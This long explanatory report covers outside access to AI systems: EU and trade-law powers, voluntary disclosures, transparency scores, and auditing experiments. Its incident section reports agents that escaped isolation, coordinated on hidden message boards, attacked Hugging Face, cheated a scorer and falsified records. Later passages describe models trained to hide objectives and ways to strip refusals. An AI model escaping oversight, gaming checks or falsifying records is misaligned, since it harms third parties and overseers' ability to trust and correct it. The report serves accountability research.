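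Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office may do this only if the information it has obtained is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an investigation of those risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover white-box access, though a developer could dispute that because the article does not mention weights.

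A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The confidentiality duties are the same as for high-risk systems.

The Commission has held both powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying rules. The main requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until these requirements apply, an authority cannot assess a high-risk system against them, so it cannot meet the first condition for demanding source code.

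It is harder to tell whether the Commission has used its own powers, because neither article obliges it to announce a request or publish the answer, and a structured dialogue may leave no public record. The Commission has shown that it will pursue a large technology company under another law, the Digital Services Act, in its case against X.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

A government that wants to inspect foreign software may also have to check its trade agreements. Several trade agreements forbid the governments that signed them to demand source code from each other's companies. Supporters want to stop governments from requiring companies to reveal their secrets in order to enter a market, especially if the secrets might reach a local competitor. Critics fear that the same clauses could stop governments from inspecting software for safety problems or discrimination.

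The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, prohibits a government from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. But a regulator or court may demand either for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case, provided it guards against unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore order one American vendor to produce its code during an inquiry, but would find it much harder to defend a law requiring every American vendor to deposit its code before selling there.

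The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has narrower exceptions. It lets courts, administrative tribunals and competition authorities demand code, but its specific exception for other regulators covers only the safety of users online. An EU authority that wanted the code of a British hiring tool under Article 74 would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, and the company could contest whether they applied.

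The EU's later trade agreement with New Zealand preserves the right of regulators, courts and certification bodies to examine source code before or after a product goes on sale, including to check compliance with laws against discrimination and bias. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a rule protecting source code in global talks on digital trade, saying it needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies at home.

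None of these clauses would have protected BOSCO, which a government wrote for its own use. They also leave public buyers free to negotiate for source code in a purchase contract. It is less clear whether a clause about "source code" protects the weights of a trained model, which no programmer wrote.

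## What AI developers have opened by choice

AI developers have opened four kinds of material by choice: scientific code, ranking code, documents about their models, and weights. For example, X published the code that ranks its users' posts, and OpenAI let anyone download the weights of its gpt-oss models. Some of these releases followed a protest or came while regulators were investigating, so "by choice" is a loose description. But no law or court set the terms, and each developer decided what to leave out.

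### AlphaFold 3: code after a protest

AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Anyone could download the code and trained model weights of AlphaFold 2, and other researchers adapted them to design new proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The company published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code or weights.

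Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 through a website that allowed each user ten predictions a day, for non-commercial use only. They also got pseudocode, an outline of the method that a computer cannot run. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to the journal's editors, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that this was too little to test the paper's claims. At ten predictions a day, one user would need more than three months to test 1,000 molecules. A laboratory could get around that limit with several accounts, but the website also refused new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not use it to test one of the paper's central claims, that AlphaFold 3 can predict how such molecules bind to proteins. Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months.

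One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He had asked for the code repeatedly and never received it.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal's code-sharing policy allowed exceptions, that editors considered biosecurity among other factors, and that reviewers could see pseudocode instead. An opinion article in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason. A commercial motive seems more likely, because DeepMind had developed the program with Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off, and rival drug companies would have wanted to use it.

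The protest soon led the developers to promise that they would release the model for academic use within six months. More than 500 scientists had signed the letter by then, and the number later passed 1,000, according to GEN. The developers released the model on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

Anyone can now download the code for running AlphaFold 3, but researchers have to apply for the weights. Google DeepMind grants access at its "sole discretion" and aims to answer within three working days. The terms allow non-commercial use by universities, non-profits, journalists and government bodies. A university laboratory that gets the weights can run as many predictions as its computers allow, on a wider range of molecules than the website accepts. Drug companies cannot get the weights under these terms, which is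 one reason to want an independent version. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes one such effort, by a group whose executive committee chair is a biotech executive.

IsoDDE, the next model in the line after AlphaFold 3, is closed. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the drug design engine on its own website on 10 February and described it as more accurate than AlphaFold 3. Scientific American reports that the system is proprietary and that the 27-page technical report offers little help to anyone hoping to match its results. Wankowicz and her co-authors had written that AlphaFold 3's level of disclosure would have suited an announcement on a company website. Because Isomorphic announced IsoDDE that way, scientists had no journal policy or editor to appeal to.

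Google makes the weights of AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, available to organisations. Under the *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, the company decides who gets the weights and restricts how they are used. It has not released its biology model closest to producing a saleable drug.

### X's ranking code

Twitter, as X was then called, first published its recommendation algorithm on 31 March 2023. An analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute found that it was a standard system for predicting engagement. Machine-learning models estimate how likely a user is to take actions such as replying to a post or reporting it, and the program uses these estimates to rank posts. Twitter released neither the models nor the data they had learned from. A former executive told Fortune (2023) that showing the code without the data was mostly "smoke and mirrors".

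Elon Musk, who owns X, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the company's new algorithm within seven days, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X published the code on 20 January, PPC Land (2026) reports. A neural network called Phoenix now makes the predictions, and the program combines them in a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i m_i \times P(\text{user takes action } i)$$

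Here *m* is a multiplier, positive for a reply and negative for a block. X published the sum but withheld the multipliers, as heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains.

helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* gives multipliers for the 2023 system, which it attributes to a leaked file. A reply that the post's author engaged with had a multiplier of 75, and a report had one of about −369. If a post has a 4 per cent chance of getting such a reply and a 1 per cent chance of being reported, the reply adds 3 points and the report subtracts 3.7, so the post loses points overall. With a multiplier of −100 for reports, the same post would gain 2 points, so someone who has the formula without the multipliers cannot tell whether the post gains or loses.

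X also withheld Phoenix's internal parameters and training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and worried that it gave a false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit. X deserves some credit, since no other major social network has opened any of its ranking code. Outsiders can see from the code which kinds of action count for or against a post, but not whether X favours one party's posts, because that depends on the missing parameters and on what users see.

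*X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an analysis produced partly by chatbots, reports that a further release on 15 May 2026 included a small demonstration model but not the model X runs. The analysis also counted only two sets of changes in the public repository, although Musk's schedule called for about five releases by then. This is weak evidence that X missed the schedule, because it may have combined earlier updates.

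Researchers would learn more from data on what appears on the platform than from the code. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles qualified researchers to public data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking that law, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access, for example by forbidding them to collect public posts automatically. X published the new code about six weeks later, and heise doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

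If X released its code to satisfy regulators, the code was a poor substitute for data. ProPublica could measure COMPAS's error rates without the formula because it had the scores and records of later arrests. Researchers studying X have had parts of the code but have struggled to get the data.

### System cards, specifications and prompts

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to include.

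*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies had disclosed about their main models. Twelve had published results on what their model could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their model for risks before release and published the results at release. Just two provided the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

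None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can do well from memory, so a reader of the card cannot tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

Developers sometimes disclose less about newer models than about older ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how staff and automated systems enforced its usage rules through warnings, suspensions and bans. Its system card for o3, a newer model, said much less about enforcement. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

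System cards contain measurements, while other documents describe how a developer wants its model to behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which cover topics including honesty, dangerous requests and whose instructions take priority. Both companies also use these documents to guide training. Some developers also publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation before the user's first message.

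In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts so that the public could see future changes. Publishing them addresses that particular fault, as long as the published prompt is the one Grok receives. Outsiders can check this only indirectly, for example by getting Grok to repeat its instructions.

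A published statement of intended behaviour does not show how a system actually behaves. When programmers wrote a rule into BOSCO, the program applied it, rightly or wrongly, in every case. Developers cannot write a sentence from the Model Spec into a neural network's weights in the same way. They reward answers that fit the document on the examples they have thought to include, and the model may learn something slightly different that shows up only in an unfamiliar case. A system prompt is an input like any other, so a model may fail to follow it, or a persistent user may persuade the model to disregard it. Even conventional software can depart from its description, as New York's DNA program did.

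Researchers can still test a model against its published specification. Suppose the specification says that the model should not flatter users. A researcher with black-box access could submit the same weak essays several hundred times, claim to have written them half the time, and compare the marks. If the model gives higher marks when the researcher claims to be the author, the developer can't say that it intended the difference.

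Statements of intent are also easy to make. In the survey by Wan and colleagues, xAI met three of the four criteria on behaviour policy but none of the five on risks, and it tied for the lowest total score.

### Open weights

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published the weights of their main models. Competition from these free models is a more likely reason for the release than legal or public pressure, since no court or petition had demanded OpenAI's weights.

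Anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access without signing an agreement. A researcher can study the model's activations or test how easily further training removes its safeguards. Researchers can also keep an exact copy, so others can repeat an experiment years later. If a model runs only on a company's servers, the company may change or retire it before anyone can check a published result.

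Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. A researcher can measure how well an open model answers medical questions, but may be unable to rule out that the questions were in its training data. A public consortium in Switzerland released its model's weights, data and training code, so publishing everything is possible, but a public consortium has less to lose to competitors than a company does.

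Few laboratories can afford to run the strongest open models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the leader on a widely used capability index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on that index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla cites an estimate that open models lag closed ones by about four months. Open models are therefore a reasonable guide to what closed models could do a few months earlier. They are a weaker guide to how a particular closed model behaves, because its owner trained it differently and may have added separate safeguards.

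A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. If OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can correct the flaw for everyone or switch the model off. Downloaded copies run without any contact with OpenAI, so the company can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can change the licence for later downloads, but this won't stop someone who already has a copy and means to misuse it. Anyone with a copy can also train out its safeguards and share the result.

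Governments worry more about open weights than about open code mainly because a release is permanent. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Developers can, however, stop releasing weights. The French company Mistral published the weights of an early model, Mistral 7B, but not those of its later Medium 3. Outside researchers can still study the old model, though it becomes less relevant as customers move to the new one.

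### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The index by Wan and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. The latest edition, published in December 2025, scores each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no criteria, with one point for each that the company's public disclosures satisfy. Of these criteria, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects.

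Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. Most of the best-known developers were in the middle, with 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google and 35 for OpenAI. Some developers that release open weights still scored below average, with 32 for DeepSeek, 31 for Meta and 26 for Alibaba.

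The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this fall. But the two latest editions are hard to compare, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 criteria, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent, and these reports can include facts that the researchers would not have found themselves.

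Still, part of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some withheld facts they had disclosed before. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it disclosed nothing on the subject. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

A company can score high on the index without behaving well or making true disclosures. It earns a point for disclosing a policy on deleting data, for instance, whether or not it deletes anything. Companies can also earn some points by saying they lack the information and naming who has it.

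### What companies keep, and their reasons

The index's results by subject show a clear pattern in what companies open. The table gives the average share of available points the 13 companies earned in each subject.

| Subject | Example of what the index asks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use | Which uses the company forbids | 69% |
| Release | Terms of use and a log of changes | 69% |
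| Behaviour policy | What the model should refuse to do | 67% |
| Capabilities | Results of tests before release | 40% |
| Risks | Results of risk tests before release | 32% |
| Data acquisition | Largest sources of licensed data | 31% |
| Computing power | Amount used in the final training run | 26% |
| Usage | What people use the model for | 25% |
| Data properties | Size and languages of the training data | 15% |

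Companies disclose the most about their rules for customers and their intentions for the model. Customers need to know the rules, and terms of use also help a company defend itself in court. Companies disclose less about test results, and more about capabilities than risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results attract buyers, whereas a published risk could help someone sue. Companies disclose the least about the material that would let an outsider check their claims or work out who has been affected.

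Lawsuits also give companies a reason to keep quiet about training data, because a list of sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for copying their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

The companies mostly cite competition and security as reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that revealing training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it, and that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could let rivals or criminals reconstruct its methods. It also said that the industry had no standard way to report environmental effects and that the cost of building a model was highly confidential.

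Google's objection to disclosing computing power is plausible, because a rival could learn from how much a successful model needed. Its objection to environmental reporting is weaker. Readers can use Meta's published estimate that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases, for example, even if another company would have counted differently. Security concerns also do not justify withholding all information about security. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, sufficiently described how they protect their weights from theft.

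IBM's score shows that a company can meet all 34 criteria on resources and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and is not competing to build the most capable model. Its example therefore does not show how much the same disclosures would harm OpenAI or Google. The developers whose models probably took the most computing power to train also disclose the least about how much they used.

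Some companies refused to take part in the index. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said such transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The second reason is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

Most of the objections about competition and security apply to publication, not to confidential audits. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise training data scores in future editions of their transparency index, where companies have disclosed least in that area.

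## The outside investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI gave outsiders confidential access to its records in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into another company. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. KQED reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

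OpenAI then allowed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR had just called for independent inquiries into serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wanted such inquiries to establish the agents' motives and how training and deployment had produced them. OpenAI agreed to an inquiry that covered the motives but not the training.

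### The terms

METR published its findings and the terms of its access on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

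The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had meant to release them;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last one and also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies.

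Within those limits, METR read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which METR could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that ran the other 5 per cent, including a version with its safeguards removed. METR therefore had less than black-box access to the research model, though it had unusually deep outside-the-box access to the records of what that model had done.

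OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, though METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR could also state at the top of the public report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that the text did not mention, and it stated that OpenAI had not.

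These terms were looser than METR's usual ones. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. But pre-release testing would not normally cover a research model that a company never plans to release.

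### What METR found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how an automated scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers by another route. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for this, but OpenAI had never switched on that check. In a sample of 100 agents, learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Early accounts, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking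 incident was a warning shot* (2026), had reported that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test.

Agents also falsified their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the cases METR found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

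Some of this was already public. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own servers, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had told a security conference in August about the message boards. But without the transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out why the agents attacked, found the falsified records or learned how rarely the agents thought of warning anyone. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's account quotes essentially none of the agents' reasoning.

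METR would have missed much of this if it had left after the two days originally planned.

| Visit | Records available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 285; all the main board's messages, but only late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with more time and answers about how OpenAI had selected them | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the attack |
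| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A nearly complete record, which revealed the falsified entries |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR asked for a broader set on 3 August, and OpenAI declined, saying it would take too long to assemble. Less than two weeks later, after METR had reported that the smaller set was probably missing important events, OpenAI provided most of what METR wanted. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have let the weaker report go out, but METR had no power to require the broader set.

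### What METR could not establish

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). METR therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The reviewing agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the agent reviewing it did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

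METR also could not rule out subtler falsification, which might leave no trace in a transcript. It did not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether they would have achieved their aim if they had kept running. It had to take OpenAI's word on several points, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

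METR concluded that the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour, because the impossible tasks (30 to 40 per cent of the total, by the test designers' estimate) pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The model had been deactivated, so METR could not run the same agents on solvable tasks and count how many still cheated.

### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office testified at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

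The reason is the definition of a reportable incident, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) analyses. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. One requires at least bodily injury, and another requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

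Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the first condition was open to debate, because nobody had yet disclosed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The second was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not designed the exercise to provoke an escape. They thought the third was the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and any increase in the risk of catastrophe was hard to show.

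METR's findings strengthen the case on deception. Agents falsified records kept by OpenAI's systems and often reasoned about how to get past the company's automated security checks. But METR discovered the successful falsification only on its third visit, five days after the official testified. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that the law makes a report depend on facts that often only an investigation uncovers. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary.

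The public therefore learned about OpenAI's part in the incident because the company chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law it originally opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About five weeks after METR's report, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that they might have shared material with an outside AI safety organisation.

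On 9 October, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its dismissal of three safety researchers had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not specify what the three had done.

The researchers blamed the company's commercial interests. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. In their open letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into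 the company.

METR is central to Korbak's account, while OpenAI's public explanation mentions only sensitive information. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it more than company policy allows. Outsiders cannot judge whether that happened without seeing the messages and the policy, and nobody has published either. It is also not public whether Korbak's disputed communication concerned the Hugging Face investigation.

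Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss an employee over contact with METR, the dismissal may hinder future investigations. METR relied on staff to explain how the data had been assembled, and praised them for being forthcoming. Employees who do not know what their colleague did wrong have good reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing rules on what staff may tell an invited investigator.

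### What consent made possible, and what it cost

METR's investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication. Civio waited more than seven years for BOSCO's code, and UnitedHealth's patients needed more than two years to get an order for documents. A hostile investigator with a court order might also have struggled to get nine busy researchers to explain their data during a crisis.

But the terms left out most of what would reflect on OpenAI. All seven questions were about the agents and their test, and the company's safeguards, security response and training methods were out of scope. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company engaged other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR had no authority to check that work. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe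 METR's inquiry as the only external investigation of the breach.

Dependence on OpenAI's goodwill may also have affected how METR wrote. METR acknowledged that its judgement calls on drafting and redactions were influenced by its awareness that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, though it stood by its conclusions. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. That is too dismissive of a report that discloses its terms and contains so much unflattering detail, but the underlying point is sound, because OpenAI could have refused the second and third visits for any reason and can decline to invite METR next time.

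OpenAI has real reasons for confidentiality. The redacted passages included details of how it had trained and used the research model, which competitors would like to know. Rivals could also use the raw reasoning to train their own models if they had enough of it. Some details concerned other companies' services that the agents had used or attacked, and publishing them might have helped the next attacker. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, so early conclusions could have been wrong. Companies will also probably share less if they expect to lose control of what they share.

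These are reasons to control what METR published, but they do less to explain why OpenAI also restricted what METR could examine, because OpenAI's right to redact already protected its secrets. The clearest example is the research model's training. METR could have studied it in confidence and published only whether the training had encouraged the agents to cheat.

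## How much access an auditor needs

METR could read the records of OpenAI's research model but could not run it. Most outside evaluators are in the opposite position. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can typically send a model questions and read its answers, but learn little about how the company built it and get days rather than weeks to finish. The safety group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. How much such an evaluation can find depends on what the evaluator is looking for. Several experiments since 2025 have tried to measure how much difference deeper access makes.

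### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Some of their reasons apply to the hypothetical loan model. An inspector can try only a tiny share of the possible applicants and cannot separate the model from the rules around it. They also argued that black-box explanations are unreliable, because methods based on changing an input and observing the output often misidentify what caused a decision, and a chatbot's account of its reasoning tends not to match how it reached the answer.

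An auditor who has the weights can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer. Prompts found this way often look like gibberish, so a person typing questions would almost never find them. The auditor can also train the model further. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge often remains, and a small number of new training examples can undo almost all the refusals. A black-box test that found only refusals would be little evidence of what a thief could do with the weights.

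Some of this evidence supports white-box access less than it seems to. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by working them out on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones, so they did not need the closed models' weights.

Outside-the-box access has the clearest advantage when the fault lies in the training data. Researchers who searched widely used data sets found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Nobody could have established that the material was there by querying a model.

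While lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which does not contain what a model has learned, but the argument does not apply to weights or training data.

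Casper and colleagues surveyed what auditors could do with each kind of access but did not compare auditors who had different amounts of access. Later experiments have made that comparison.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "auditing game" that Samuel Marks and colleagues staged in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, which did not know the objective, then tried to find it by testing the model's behaviour, studying its internal computations and searching its training data.

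Several teams in the game identified both the objective and the flaws it exploited, relying heavily on samples of the training data. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could only send queries to the model through an application programming interface (API), while a successful team had both the weights and the data. Because the failed team lacked both, the game cannot show how much the weights contributed. It is better evidence for opening training data than for opening the model.

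In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with an AI system as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

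The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the model's internals. The tool removed the chat format, so that the model continued whatever text it was given, and used a second AI model to write many varied openings. Removing the chat format made almost no difference without the second model's openings.

White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On other models they often made no difference or made results worse. One tool, which altered the model's activations to push it towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

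This suggests that deeper access does not always produce a better audit, but it does not show that internals are useless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find accurate evidence and still not help, because the auditor barely used the tool, could not tell the evidence from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable auditor might do better. None of the tools included the training data that had mattered most in the earlier game.

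The result suggests a small concession that developers could make. A company can let an auditor remove the chat format, which users of a chat window normally cannot do, without handing over any weights.

Both experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool which finds planted behaviours may not help as much with those that arise naturally. *AuditBench* supports the first warning. Its best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on descriptions of the behaviour, but lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

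### How to measure a trade between access, data and compute

An auditor who cannot get more access may still be able to send more queries or use more computing power. Goyal and colleagues set out in November 2026 to measure when this works. In place of a human auditor, they used a small neural network called a probe, which they trained to carry out the audit. They varied three resources:

- access, from the model's output alone, to the probabilities or raw score behind it, to its hidden layers (the successive stages of its computation), beginning with the layer nearest the output;
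- data, meaning the number of queries to the model;
- compute, meaning the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They trained new probes for every combination and tested them on cases left out of training. They ran each combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's random starting point.

They then drew level curves, like the contour lines on a map, each joining the combinations of resources that produced equally good audits. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If the curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

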